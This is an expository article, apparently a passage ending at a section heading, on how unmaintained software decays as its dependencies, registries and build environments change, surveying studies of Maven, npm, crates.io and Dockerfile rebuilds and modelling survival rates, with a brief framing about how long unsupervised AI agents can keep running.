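# How fast unmaintained software stops working, and what that implies for unsupervised AI agents

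## What it means for untended software to decay

Software decay, also called software rot or bit rot, happens when a program can no longer be built or run even though nobody has changed its code. The code itself doesn't wear out, and Eick, Graves and colleagues (1999) observed in *Does Code Decay?* that software in an unchanging environment can "function essentially forever as it was originally designed". Programs decay because their environments change. A program needs other people's code, a language runtime (the software that executes programs in a given language), an operating system, hardware, and often services on distant computers. Together with the program's own code, these make up its stack, and the people in charge of each piece change or withdraw it on their own schedule.

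Usually someone notices when software breaks and repairs it. How long a program lasts without repair is an empirical question that matters for research code after a project ends, for abandoned websites, and for AI agents, which are systems in which a language model acts through ordinary software. An unsupervised agent still depends on its software stack, and unless the agent can repair that stack, the stack's decay limits how long the agent runs.

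### A program that breaks while nobody touches it

Suppose a shop's bookkeeper writes a small Python program in 2022. Every night, it adds the day's sales to a running table, converting foreign-currency sales at an exchange rate it fetches from a web service. It uses pandas, a free Python library for tabular data, and adds rows with the pandas function `append`. Pandas is a dependency, meaning outside software that the program uses. The program's installation instructions list only "pandas", with no version number, so an installation tool downloads the newest version from PyPI. PyPI is Python's package registry, a public store from which such tools fetch packages. The equivalents for JavaScript and Java are npm and Maven Central.

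The program works, though the bookkeeper may see a warning, because the pandas developers deprecated `append` in version 1.4.0, meaning that they gave notice of its removal. *What's new in 2.0.0* (2023) dates the release of pandas 2.0.0 to 3 April 2023. That version no longer has the function, as Built In's *How to Fix AttributeError* explains. A month later the shop buys a new computer, and someone installs the program from the same recipe. The tool now fetches pandas 2.0.1. The program starts, reads the day's sales and halts at the line with `append`, with an error message that a "DataFrame" (pandas' word for a table) has no attribute "append". Nobody has changed the program or the recipe, but "the newest pandas" refers to different software in May 2023 than it did in 2022.

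The bookkeeper is invented, but the rest of the case is real. Plotly, a charting library, also called `append`. On 5 May 2023, 32 days after the release, the developer alexcjohnson (2023), in *Px pandas2*, replaced it with `concat`, which pandas had offered since at least version 0.13. The repair was easy, but until someone made it, a program that used the affected part of Plotly could fail even if its author had never called `append`, because pandas was a transitive dependency (a dependency of a dependency). Applications commonly depend on dozens or hundreds of libraries, direct and transitive, according to *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of research on breaking changes, which are changes in a package or service that can make programs written for the earlier version fail.

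Hinsen (2017), in *Sustainable software and reproducible research*, objects to the word "rot" because it places the fault in the software rather than in what the software depends on. He prefers "collapse", as when an earthquake brings down a house. He divides scientific computing into four layers: operating systems and compilers at the bottom, then general scientific libraries, then the tools of a single discipline, and finally the scripts of a single project. A change in any layer can break the layers above it, and the scripts are especially vulnerable because almost nobody maintains them once the project is over. The lower layers change for reasons unrelated to the scripts, such as security fixes or a vendor's interest in selling replacements. Hinsen notes that banks have kept COBOL programs running for decades, so stable foundations are possible, though banks maintain those programs.

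A build recipe can't always fix problems low in the software stack. In *Code that Doesn't Rot* (2022), a programmer recalls trying to run other researchers' code and finding that each release of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, needed a specific version of the Nvidia graphics driver. Installing an older driver required administrator rights, which the programmer often lacked. These problems aren't limited to Python. *Software Resurrection* (2022) describes an attempt to compile and test a twenty-year-old release of the SQLite database engine on a modern machine. The attempt ran into several problems. For example, a program can no longer read one field in a data structure of the Tcl language unless it first defines a particular macro.

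The bookkeeper could have avoided the failure by pinning, which means recording the exact versions to install later (`pandas==1.4.0`), often in a lock file. Many people do not do this. In a forum discussion of his work, *Why "collapse" (not "rot") is the way to think about software problems*, Hinsen remarks that scientific code typically lists its dependencies with no version at all or with something like "2.3 or higher". A repaired program can also break again. Version 3.0.0 of pandas, released in January 2026, contains more breaking changes, and pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026) advises users to install version 2.3 first because it prints warnings about some of them, though these warnings are of little use if nobody reads the program's output.

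### Other things that go by the same name

Much of the classic literature on ageing software concerns problems other than programs ceasing to run. *Software Aging* (Parnas, 1994) describes two kinds of ageing, one in which a product's owners fail to modify it as needs change and another in which people who do not understand the design modify it badly. Parnas illustrated the first with one of his own programs from 1960, which "would do its job perfectly today (if I could find a Bendix computer)", but which nobody would want. That program is old in his sense because users have come to expect more. If it no longer runs, that is because the computer it needs is hard to find.

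Lehman's first law of software evolution holds that a program in use undergoes continual change or "becomes progressively less useful", as quoted in *Laws of Software Evolution*. Lehman (1980) reported in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* that about 70% of American spending on programs in 1977 went on maintenance. But maintenance in this literature includes new features as well as repairs, so the figure doesn't show how many programs would have stopped working if that spending had stopped.

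Eick and colleagues consider code decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, judged by the cost of a change, the time it takes and the quality of the result. They studied more than fifteen years of records from a telephone switching system with about 100 million lines of source code and over 10,000 developers. One finding was that changes came to spread more widely through the code over time. By their definition, correct code can still be decayed. They also say that decay results from earlier changes and never happens naturally, although edits in one region of the code can harm another. The bookkeeper's program, by contrast, failed because it needed an edit that nobody made.

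*Software evolution*, an article in *PeerJ Computer Science*, measures how long individual lines of code last before a developer edits or deletes them. In the median of its 89 open-source projects, half of the lines had gone after 2.37 years. This is not a half-life for untended software, because nobody edits or deletes lines in an untended program. The researchers kept only projects with changes in at least 85% of weeks, on the ground that code in dormant projects shows no ageing to model.

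Technical lag, the subject of *MALTA* (2026), is the distance between the software versions a program uses and some standard, such as the newest versions available. A program with pinned versions falls further behind with every release but may still run perfectly well. Lag therefore measures how out of date a program is, not whether it fails, though it may indicate how hard the program will be to update. *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025), however, uses "aging decay" both for software that has become outdated and for software that has become incompatible with current systems. Readers therefore need to know how a study defines "decay" to interpret the rate it reports.

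### Four exposures to change

Whether the bookkeeper's program survives the spring of 2023 depends on how the shop keeps it.

The release of pandas 2.0.0 does not affect the program if it is left running on the old computer, because the old pandas is already in memory and no tool fetches another. The threats to a program left running are problems with the machine and faults that accumulate in the program itself. Parnas called these accumulating faults "kidney failure" and distinguished them from ageing. The program gradually slows because it fails to release memory it has finished with or because its files grow.

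A stored copy that somebody restarts is nearly as well protected. Today this is usually a container image, which is a copy of a program together with its file system, including its packages. The bookkeeper's image would still hold the 2022 version of pandas, but it would start on whatever operating-system kernel, processor and graphics driver the host machine now has, so the PyTorch user's driver problem can come back. Images do fall behind. *MALTA* cites a study by Zerouali and colleagues in which every Debian-based image examined showed some technical lag, though this is not evidence that any of them had stopped working.

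Rebuilding broke the program. To rebuild is to produce a runnable program again from its source code or recipe, usually by downloading the dependencies afresh, so the result depends on the date. A Dockerfile, for example, is a recipe for a container image. Restarting an existing image brings back the old packages, while rebuilding from a Dockerfile that doesn't pin package versions brings in new ones. *BUMP* (2024), which presents a collection of dependency updates that reproducibly break programs, notes that some breakages in earlier studies can no longer be reproduced because they depended on the state of the package manager at one moment and on the operating system in use.

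A program that calls a remote service, such as one that supplies exchange rates, depends on the service's operator every time it calls, and no stored copy protects it. If the operator changes the format of the answer or retires the service (shuts it down, rather than deprecating it, which only gives notice), the program fails in the same way whether it has been running since 2022 or started this morning. This exposure is in addition to whichever of the others applies. Installing a program adds another brief exposure, because the registry must be up and still offer the right files.

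Registry studies and attempts to build old source code are mainly about rebuilding, so their rates don't apply to a program that nobody rebuilds.

### Survival, failure rate and half-life

The measures come from reliability engineering. NIST's handbook *Assessing Product Reliability* defines the survival function, S(t), as the probability that a unit lasts beyond time t. For a group of programs, this is the share still working at t. The failure rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that a program still working stops working. NIST reserves failure rates for things that nobody repairs, which fits untended software. Software that repairs itself would need a different calculation.

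When the rate is constant,

S(t) = exp(−λt).

The half-life is the time after which half of the group has failed. Setting S(t) to one half gives a half-life of ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ. A part with a 5% chance of failing in a year has a λ of about 0.051 per year and a half-life of about 13.5 years.

Suppose a program needs 20 such parts and fails as soon as one of them does. NIST's rule for components in series is to add the failure rates and multiply the survival probabilities. The chance that all 20 parts survive the year is 0.95 to the power 20, or 36%. The rates add up to about 1.03 per year, so the program's half-life is about eight months, although each part on its own would probably last more than a decade.

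The calculation assumes a constant rate and independent parts, and both assumptions often fail. *Exponential*, a page of the same NIST handbook, recommends the constant-rate model where neither early failures nor wear-out is a concern. Software fails because of particular events, so its risk can change suddenly. For someone rebuilding the bookkeeper's program, the risk from `append` was nil on 2 April 2023, but failure was certain soon afterwards. The rate can also change because a group contains different kinds of program. If half the programs have a 50% yearly chance of failing and the other half 5%, the group loses 27.5% of its members in the first year but only about 20% of the remainder in the second. The rate falls because half of the fragile programs have already failed, although no single program has become safer. Projecting the first year's rate forward would therefore predict too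 many failures. NIST suggests treating a changing rate as a series of short periods, each with its own average, and a λ from any one study is best read as such an average for the years it covers.

Parts share causes of loss, so their failures are not independent. Twenty packages may all need the same version of Python, or come from one registry. If a single event takes out either all 20 parts or none, the chance of surviving the year is 95% instead of 36%, and weaker shared causes give a chance somewhere between. With backups, shared causes instead make total loss more likely. Two independent services with a 5% yearly risk each will both be lost in only one year out of 400, but if both sit with one hosting company that goes under, they are lost together. Some failures also come from combinations of parts, as when two packages work separately but conflict when together, and these can push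 survival below 36%.

Counting the parts is not straightforward either. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* notes that transitive dependencies often include code that the program never reaches. Losing that code need not affect a running program, but it may still prevent installation. The programmer in *Code that Doesn't Rot* sometimes got a program working by deleting a listed dependency that it did not really use.

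### Why a study needs a baseline

A failure rate counts things that worked and then stopped. NIST distinguishes defects present at time zero, which escaped the final test, from defects that appear over time. Time-zero defects are common in software. *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (Keahey, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) lists problems reviewers meet when they try to run the code behind computer-science papers, including missing dependencies, undescribed hardware, broken links, and repositories that lack the author's local modifications. It also notes in the same list that "unmaintained software decays". These problems can all look alike to someone who downloads the code five years later and gets an error. But code that ran only on its author's laptop, because of a package the setup instructions never mentioned, has not decayed, since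 it never worked for anyone else.

The same success rate can imply very different rates of decay, depending on how many programs worked at the start. Suppose a team tries 100 five-year-old programs and gets 40 to run. If all 100 originally ran for other people, the half-life is about 3.8 years, assuming a constant rate of decay. If only 70 did, including those 40, it is 6.2 years. If only those 40 ever did, there has been no decay.

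A study therefore needs evidence that the same code once ran for somebody other than its author. Some conferences provide this by having reviewers try the code that accompanies a paper and award badges, one of which certifies that the code can be executed and performs as described. Keahey and colleagues doubt that anyone makes much use of the code after this one-time check, but the check establishes a date when the code worked. Without such a date, a study can compare failure rates for code of different ages, though this gives weaker evidence. If code from last year fails about as often as code from ten years ago, the failures are more likely due to faults present from the start than to decay, though packaging habits may also have changed in between.

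## How often package updates break the programs that use them

Package registries keep old releases, so researchers can test the effects of an update years later. They take a program that works with one release of a package, swap in a later release and check whether the program still works. If it doesn't, they can attribute the failure to the update.

### From a changed interface to a broken program

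The studies that take the least work examine only the package itself. A package's public interface is the set of functions, types and other named parts that outside code may use. A tool compares two successive releases and lists the parts of the interface that were removed or changed, and researchers use these lists to calculate the share of releases with a breaking change. To find out whether those changes do any harm, they then check whether client programs, meaning programs that depend on the package, use the affected parts.

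The two steps can produce very different results. *Semantic versioning and impact of breaking changes in the Maven repository* (Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser, 2017) gives a small example in which a library's new release changes two functions. `foo` now requires a number as input, and `doStuff` returns text instead of a whole number. A client that calls `foo()` without a number no longer compiles. A client that uses only a third function still compiles, although a comparison tool would count the release as breaking.

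Many clients don't use the methods (functions) that an update breaks. According to *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, other libraries never use 87% of the public methods on Maven Central. Maintainers don't seem to avoid breaking popular methods, which break at roughly the same rate as the rest, perhaps because maintainers often can't tell which of their methods people use.

Semantic versioning warns clients about breaking changes through version numbers of the form MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH. Developers raise the major number when they make incompatible changes, the minor number when they add features compatibly, and the patch number when they fix bugs compatibly. Versions below 1.0.0 come with no promise of compatibility. The pandas developers followed this rule when they removed `append` in 2.0.0, a major release. The removal still broke the bookkeeper's program because the installation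 recipe accepted any version.

### Maven Central

Raemaekers and his co-authors studied a July 2011 snapshot of Maven Central containing 144,934 jar files (archives of compiled Java code) from 22,205 libraries. They compared successive releases using Clirr, a tool that checks whether programs compiled against the old release would still link to the new one. Of 80,589 updates, 30.0% contained at least one breaking change. Breaking changes were as common in minor releases as in major ones, so version numbers were little help in predicting whether an update would break a program. The researchers consider their figures underestimates because Clirr doesn't detect changes in what a function does if its interface stays the same.

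*Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) repeated the work with a more accurate tool, first on the old snapshot and then on one that ran to 2018 and yielded 119,879 updates. The table shows the share of updates with at least one breaking change.

| Type of release | Raemaekers and colleagues, data to 2011 | Ochoa and colleagues, data to 2011 | Ochoa and colleagues, data to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
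| Major | 35.9% | 72.7% | 61.8% |
| Minor | 35.7% | 50.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch | 23.8% | 24.2% | 14.6% |
| Minor and patch together | 29.0% | 30.5% | 20.1% |
| All | 30.0% | 32.2% | 22.0% |

On the old data, the replication and the original study agree about how often minor and patch releases break something. They differ over major releases, where the replication's newer tool found twice as many breaks. The replication rejects the claim that developers break interfaces without regard to version numbers, and people often cite it as a rebuttal. But much of its milder picture comes from the later years, as the share of minor and patch releases with a breaking change fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. It also counted only libraries with at least one outside client, and ignored parts of an interface that developers had marked as unstable.

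The replication's best-known figure is that 83.4% of updates comply with semantic versioning. Every major release and every release below 1.0.0 counts as compliant, because semantic versioning allows breaking changes in them. The figure therefore measures whether developers follow the numbering rules rather than how often updates break programs. A program that always installs the newest release can fail just as badly after a permitted breaking change as after a prohibited one.

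For unmaintained software, the more useful figure is the share of a library's clients, the programs that use it, that an update would break. Ochoa and colleagues sampled 15,701 clients and analysed code, without running it, to check whether the next release of a library would break them. It would have broken 7.9%. The share was 5.0% for patch releases, 7.8% for minor ones, 11.7% for major ones and 16.8% for releases below 1.0.0. Most clients were unaffected because they didn't use the parts that changed.

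Whether an update breaks a program also depends on how the program uses the changed part, so even an addition can break some programs. In 2013 the developers of JavaServlet, a library for web servers, added a method to a list of methods that certain classes must supply. Programs that only called the existing methods were unaffected, but a class in the Spring testing framework that had to supply the whole list would no longer compile against the new release.

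A program updated after years without maintenance skips many releases at once. *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* (Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues) therefore tested updates straight to the latest stable release. The study used Java projects that were copied from GitHub in June 2021 and compiled successfully. These contained 18,415 clients (Maven "artifacts") with 142,355 direct dependencies, 71.60% of which were out of date. A script updated the outdated dependencies one by one and recompiled the client each time. Of the roughly 70,800 updates that the script could apply, 11.58% produced a compile error.

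Some of those errors are repeats, because certain packages come in sets that share a version number and break together. Without the repeats, the figure is 9.31%. When the researchers updated one release at a time, they estimated a 4.35% chance of a compile error per step. Updating straight to the latest release is riskier because it includes the changes from every release in between. Roughly another 9% of the updates failed to build for reasons other than compile errors. In the cases the researchers inspected, the causes were packages that Maven couldn't find and configuration problems. Some of these may be side effects of the script, which could request a version that one package in a set never had.

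Transitive dependencies were the most common cause of the compile errors, accounting for 20.36% of the sample that the researchers examined by hand. Suppose program A declares a dependency on package B, and B depends on C. C is then available to A, and A's developer calls it directly without declaring it. If B's maintainers later drop C, A stops compiling. A tool that compares successive releases of B will not detect the problem, because B's own interface has not changed. Jayasuriya and colleagues found that 61.24% of clients used at least one transitive dependency directly without declaring it.

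### Ten updates at once

Someone who rebuilds an old program without pinning its dependencies' versions installs all their updates at once. Suppose ten dependencies are out of date and each update has the 11.58% chance of breaking the program. If the breaks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8842^10, or about 71%. With the 9.31% figure, it is about 62%.

Shared causes would lower the 71% figure, as in the earlier example of a program with 20 parts. In the Java study, one event sometimes broke several updates at once, producing the repeated errors that account for the difference between 11.58% and 9.31%. An incompatible version of Java also caused 3.45% of the errors in the hand-checked sample.

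Programs also differ in how exposed they are to breaking changes. One may call a few stable functions, while another relies on its libraries' internal details. If half of all programs had a 2% risk of breaking per update and the other half had a 21% risk, the average would still be close to the measured one, but about 54% of programs would break at least once in ten updates.

Updating every dependency together can also prevent some failures and cause others. In 3.89% of the sampled errors, the new release clashed with another library that the script had left at its old version, and some of those clashes would disappear if both were updated. But two new releases can also conflict with each other, which can't be detected by changing one dependency at a time. On balance, 71% seems more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate for compile errors, though none of these studies tested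 ten updates together. The figure also excludes programs that compile but then misbehave.

### npm, crates.io and PyPI

JavaScript has no compulsory compile step to reveal breaks, so *I depended on you and you broke me* (Venturini, Cogo and colleagues, 2023) used packages' own tests to find them. The study drew 384 packages at random from npm packages that had tests and a public code repository. For each release, it worked out which versions of the direct dependencies npm would have chosen on the release date, and tried to use the version of Node.js (the program that runs the code) from that time. Minor or patch releases of dependencies had broken 11.7% of the packages at some point, and 13.9% of all their releases.

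The 11.7% is the share of packages that broke at least once over their recorded history, which is a different measure from the 11.58% for Maven. The median package had 5.5 releases and nine direct dependencies in that time, so the chance of breaking per update must be much lower.

npm's conventions expose clients more than Java's do. When a developer installs a package, npm by default records a range, written with a caret, that admits later minor and patch releases but not the next major one. A fresh installation can then bring in new code without anybody asking for an update. A break can even lie dormant in such a system. In November 2015 the developers of a package called ember-cli-qunit changed the type of object that one function returned, and no harm followed. In August 2018 the developers of broccoli-plugin tightened a check on the objects it accepts, and the combination broke a client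 whose ranges admitted both. The break lasted fifteen days, in which people downloaded broccoli-plugin about 384,000 times.

That episode also shows that some breaks are resolved without any work by the client's owner. Venturini and colleagues found that the dependency's maintainers fixed 46.4% of the breaks introduced in minor releases and 61.5% of those in patch releases, in a median of seven days. When the client's developers had to adapt, or did so before the maintainers released a fix, recovery took about 134 days. An unmaintained program benefits only from the maintainers' fixes, and only if its version range allows the corrected release. Still, a rebuild that fails one week may succeed the next. The simple survival model omits this possibility because it assumes that a broken program stays broken.

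Rust's package manager, Cargo, applies a stricter rule than semantic versioning to packages below version 1.0. It treats a change in the leftmost nonzero number as breaking, so a move from 0.4.5 to 0.5.0 counts. The rule covers most of the packages (called crates) that *CratesBump* (Hassnain, 2026) collected from the crates.io registry, since 84% had never reached version 1.0. Among 1.2 million links from a client to a crate below 1.0 with an announced breaking release about to come out, only 2.2% would have accepted that release automatically, and most of those would have done so because the client's developer had written an unusually loose version range.

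Version ranges can't exclude a breaking change that is released as a minor or patch update. Hassnain checked 204 minor and patch releases of Rust packages, called crates, with cargo-semver-checks and read the code behind every warning. At least 14.9% of the minor releases and 8.7% of the patch releases broke the public interface. In 20 of the 24 breaking releases, the change would stop ordinary code that used the crate from compiling. The sample is small (the 95% interval for minor releases runs from 9.2% to 23.1%) and includes only crates that still build.

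Popular crates seem to violate semantic versioning less often. Hassnain contrasts a combined rate of 11.8% with the 3.2% that Nowak and Gruevski found across all releases of the 1,000 most-downloaded crates, though the latter two used an early version of the tool and a stricter standard of proof. Even a low rate per release adds up over time. *Accelerating package expansion in Rust through development of a semantic versioning tool* (2023) reports at least one violation in the history of 173 of the 1,000 most-downloaded crates. For Go, Hassnain cites a figure of 28.6% for the share of non-major updates that break the interface. All of these figures count changed interfaces, so the share of client programs that break should be smaller, as it was on Maven Central.

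The compile test behind the 11.58% figure has no equivalent for PyPI, because Python reports a missing function only when the program reaches the line that calls it, as happened with `append`. A survey of Python packages has to run the clients, and it can detect breakage only in the lines that run. Applying the Java percentages to Python would therefore be a mistake.

### Changes of behaviour

An update may change what a method does without changing its name, inputs or type of output. For example, a method that used to return an empty value when it couldn't find a record might now raise an error. A program that checks for the empty value still compiles, but it crashes the first time a record is missing.

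*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* cites a Java study of 296 changes in library behaviour, more than half of which altered a returned value. About a third involved the program's memory or side effects, and those caused 60 of the 112 real bugs traced to changes in behaviour. The review also notes that most of these changes arrive in minor and patch releases, which client programs tend to accept automatically, and it singles out machine-learning and data-science libraries as ones whose functions silently change what they do.

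How common these changes appear depends on whether a study examines libraries' interfaces or their clients' tests. Hassnain cites work with the Java tool Sembid that found two to four times as many interfaces with a break in behaviour as with a break in form. Yet *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) describes an experiment on 30,548 dependencies of 8,086 Maven artifacts in which only 2.30% of updates made a client's tests fail. These findings can both be true because a client uses a small part of each library and its tests exercise only some of that part.

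Tests can also fail when the program still works. In one of the npm cases, an update to terser, a tool that shortens JavaScript code, made it put an extra pair of brackets around certain functions. The code still did the same thing, but a client's test failed because it compared the text character by character. The 2.30% therefore includes some failures that would not have stopped a program and misses others that no test covered. The missed ones are worse for a program without an owner, because it can write a wrong total to the table every night without an error message.

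### Packages that disappear

A dependency can also disappear from the registry. In March 2016 the developer Azer Koçulu withdrew more than 250 packages from npm after the company that runs it sided against him in a dispute over the name of one of them, "kik". One was left-pad, eleven lines of code that add characters to the start of a text until it reaches a given length. Babel, a widely used JavaScript tool, depended on left-pad through another package, and installations began to fail around the world.

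Another developer soon published an equivalent left-pad under a new version number, but the failures continued because a package in the chain required exactly version 0.0.3. Requiring an exact version protects a program from breaking changes in later releases, but it didn't help once that version was removed. npm restored the original about two and a half hours after the failures began. Programs that were already installed were unaffected.

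Within days, npm stopped letting developers withdraw a release more than 24 hours old on their own. They had to ask the company, which would refuse if other packages depended on the release. npm later let developers withdraw a release themselves for up to 72 hours, provided no other package depends on it, and allowed later withdrawals only for packages with no dependents, few downloads and a single owner. On crates.io, developers normally "yank" a bad release instead of deleting it. New projects then won't use that release, but a project whose lock file already names it can still download it. PyPI later added yanking too. npm's rules make another left-pad less likely there, but missing packages are still one reason rebuilds of old code fail.

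### From updates to years

The registry studies give a probability per update. To turn it into a failure rate one also has to know how often the program takes updates. If it takes u updates a year and each has probability p of breaking it, then

λ = −u ln(1 − p).

Releases in the 2011 snapshot of Maven Central came 67 days apart on average, or about 5.4 a year. If a program took every release of one such library, at the 4.35% risk per step that Jayasuriya and colleagues measured, its λ would be about 0.24 per year and its half-life 2.9 years. The inputs come from different samples ten years apart, and a few very long gaps between releases distort the average, so the result is only a rough indication of scale. The calculation also treats every break as permanent.

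If a program takes no updates (u = 0), the rate at which updates break it, λ, is also zero, however careless the library's developers are. Many programs seem to be closer to zero updates a year than to 5.4, judging by the 71.60% of Java dependencies that were out of date in 2021. If an automated job rebuilds a program every night without pinning dependency versions, the program gets each new release almost immediately, including breaks that last only a week. A program that somebody reinstalls after five years misses the short-lived breaks but gets all the lasting ones at once.

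## What happens when old source code is built again

Somebody who rebuilds an old program has to deal with moved servers, deleted files and new build tools as well as package updates. Researchers simulate such a rebuild with a script that checks out a past version of a project, runs a build command and records whether the build finished and, if not, which error stopped it. Nobody fixes the errors, so the results are relevant to unmaintained software.

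These studies generally count a build as successful if it finishes, whether or not the program works. The bookkeeper's program would have counted as a success in May 2023, because it failed only when it ran. Rebuild rates can therefore overstate how many old programs still work.

### Java projects built in 2014 and again in 2020

Developers store a project's history as a series of commits, each a snapshot of the source code. In *There and Back Again*, Tufano, Palomba and colleagues copied the histories of 100 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation in September 2014. They then tried to compile every commit made since each project adopted Maven, a tool that downloads a program's dependencies and compiles it. They reported testing 219,395 commits. On average, 38% of a project's commits compiled.

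The other 62% includes commits that had decayed and commits that had never compiled for anyone. In 193 commits of Apache Oltu, the build file pointed to a library that Maven could not download in 2014. The developers may have entered a wrong reference, in which case the program didn't build for them either, or the reference may have worked at first and stopped working later. Tufano and his co-authors could not tell which. In 18 projects, no commit compiled because each project was part of a larger one and couldn't be built without it, a problem that has little to do with age. Without those projects, the average share of commits that compiled would be about 46.5%.

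Comparing old commits with new ones gives some idea of how many failures were due to decay. In the median project, 12% of the oldest quarter of commits compiled, compared with 24% of the middle half and 47% of the newest quarter. The averages are closer together, at 36%, 36% and 44%, because projects differ so widely. In at least a quarter of projects, none of the early commits compiled, while in another quarter at least 84% did. Older code seems to fail more often, which is consistent with decay, but more than half of the newest commits also failed, so much of the failure probably has other causes. The comparison also doesn't give a yearly rate, because it ranks commits by their place in a project's history, and some histories were far longer than others.

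In *Revisiting the building of past snapshots* (2022), Maes-Bermejo, Gallego and colleagues built the same commits again in 2020 and compared the results with those from 2014. They could recover the complete set of commits for only 79 of the 100 projects, four of them through Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. These projects had 101,811 commits with a Maven build file. Of these, 22,737 had compiled in 2014, and 14,480 of those (63.7%) still compiled in 2020.

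This figure is a survival rate, unlike the 38%, because all 22,737 commits had compiled before. The two attempts were about five and a half years apart, so a constant failure rate would give a half-life of roughly eight and a half years. Another 184 commits failed in 2014 but compiled in 2020, generally because a missing file had become available.

However, the 22,737 commits are not independent tests, because neighbouring commits share most of their code and dependencies. One missing file can stop hundreds of them from compiling. In Apache Oozie, an update to a single dependency that Maven could not find in 2014 made 408 commits in a row uncompilable. The typical project may also have fared worse than the typical commit. Among the 39 projects with histories of medium length, the median share of commits that compiled fell from 36% to 1.7%, although the group's total successful builds fell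 only from 9,602 to 6,049.

Some of the losses may come from differences between the two set-ups. Maes-Bermejo and his co-authors ran Maven in a container with Java 8, and they didn't have the earlier study's scripts or logs. That study reported 219,395 commits, but they counted only 174,505 in its published list. They also found Maven build files in thousands of commits where the earlier team had recorded none, and they left those commits out of the main comparison. The 63.7% also excludes the 21 projects for which they couldn't recover every commit, even though a commit can't be rebuilt without its source code.

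The table sorts the failures by the step that went wrong.

| Step that failed | All failures in 2014 | Built in 2014, failed in 2020 | 80 other projects, built in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding or downloading outside files | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| Reading the build file | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| Compiling the code | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Other | 24% | 39% | 41% |

As with left-pad, most of the commits that compiled in 2014 but failed in 2020 did so because a file was no longer available, not because a package had changed. None failed because of a compile error. According to Maes-Bermejo and colleagues, official Maven packages usually survive, but interim builds, which developers share between releases, and direct links to files are much less reliable.

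A build that can't find a dependency stops before the compiler runs, so builds with missing files may also have compile errors that haven't shown up yet. The number of compile errors fell from 2,807 to 2,544 between the two attempts because some builds that had hit compile errors the first time now failed earlier with other errors.

A program that depends on few outside files has fewer that can go missing. All 1,759 commits of Apache Qpid Proton compiled in 2014. It depended on only two libraries, both for testing, and its developers always specified major releases of them.

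The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Maes-Bermejo's team built 300,873 commits from 80 larger and more varied Java projects. About 35% of the commits with a build file compiled, and the average across projects was 42%. Nobody had tried building these commits before, so the 35% is not the share of once-working commits that still compile. Missing outside files were again the leading cause of failure, but the share of a project's history that compiled only partly matched the earlier results.

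The researchers' script caused some of those failures. For projects that used Ant, an older build tool, it tried to run a task named "compile". About 40% of the Ant failures occurred because the project had no task with that name, and in those cases the developers' own command might have worked. Of the commits that used Ant, 17% compiled, compared with 42% for Maven and 21% for Gradle, another build tool, but Ant's lower rate is partly due to how the researchers ran the builds.

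Even current code often fails to build for someone outside the project. In *A Quantitative Study of Java Software Buildability* (2017), Sulír and Porubän tried to build the latest version of more than 7,000 Java projects from GitHub, and over 38% failed. Projects that were older, larger or less recently updated failed more often. In *Local Software Buildability across Java Versions*, Sulír, Porubän and Chodarev found that using the wrong version of Java was a significant cause of failure, but that about 32% of projects failed with every version they tried. So a rebuild that uses only one version of Java, such as the one in 2020, can fail on a program that would still build with an older one.

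### Dockerfiles that once worked

A Dockerfile starts from a base image, which supplies an operating system's files and often a language runtime. It then lists commands that install packages and copy in the program. The base image behind a name such as `python:3.13-slim` can change, so a rebuild may start from a different image than the original build did.

*Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) tested whether 5,298 builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023 would still work less than two years later. The builds came from GitHub Actions, a service that automatically runs developers' build jobs and records the source code and settings used and whether each build succeeded. The researchers repeated each build in a fresh virtual machine, and 3,836 (72%) still produced a Docker image. They checked the logs for temporary problems, such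 as a full disk, and reran the affected builds, so such problems shouldn't explain many of the failures.

The sample favours self-contained builds, because it leaves out those that needed passwords or other secrets and those that relied on preparation outside Docker that the researchers couldn't confidently reproduce. Builds with more outside requirements might have done worse. Each of the 5,298 is one run of a build job, so a project may appear several times.

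Missing base images explain only 43 of the 1,462 failures, or about 3%. The researchers did not sort the rest by cause, but they tested whether following common advice on writing Dockerfiles, such as pinning package versions, predicted a successful build. Some of the rules had a statistically significant effect, but together they explained only about 5% of the variation. Dockerfiles for Docker's official images, which have a reputation for quality, did better, with 106 of 121 files from October 2023 (88%) still building.

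Many of the successful rebuilds contained different software from the original. Malka and colleagues could compare the packages in 1,096 rebuilt images with those in the 2023 originals. Only 70 pairs had the same packages in the same versions. In 690 pairs, at least one package had appeared, disappeared or moved to a different major version. The comparison doesn't show how many of those 690 rebuilt images would fail when run, but they are exposed to the kind of change that stopped the bookkeeper's program.

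Shabani and colleagues tracked Dockerfiles more closely in *Dockerfile Flakiness* (2024). According to Malka's team, they first built about 18,000 Dockerfiles, of which 55% failed. They then rebuilt the working ones every week for nine months. Of 8,132 projects, 798 (9.8%) failed to build at least once even though the Dockerfile hadn't changed. Some builds recovered, but a large proportion of the failures were permanent. If new failures had continued at the same pace for 21 months, about 21% of the projects would have been affected. That is close to the 28% that Malka's team found over a similar period, though their figure excludes builds that had failed and recovered in the meantime.

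Studies with no record that the code ever built report higher failure rates. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tried to build one Dockerfile from each of 2,000 sampled GitHub repositories whose developers had edited a Dockerfile in 2024. Only 1,123 (56%) produced an image. These projects were fairly popular and actively maintained, yet they did worse than the Dockerfiles from 2023 that nobody had updated for the test, probably because many of them would never have built under Solarin's procedure. The failures also include repositories that the script couldn't copy or open and builds that ran out of time.

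Cito and colleagues had the same problem in 2017, when 34% of a random sample of 560 Dockerfiles failed to build. Malka's team points out that some of those files may never have worked, or may have needed settings that the researchers didn't supply. Together with the first round of Shabani's experiment, this gives failure rates of 34%, 44% and 55%, but none of them measures decay, because the share of Dockerfiles that originally built is unknown.

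### Old bugs from OSS-Fuzz

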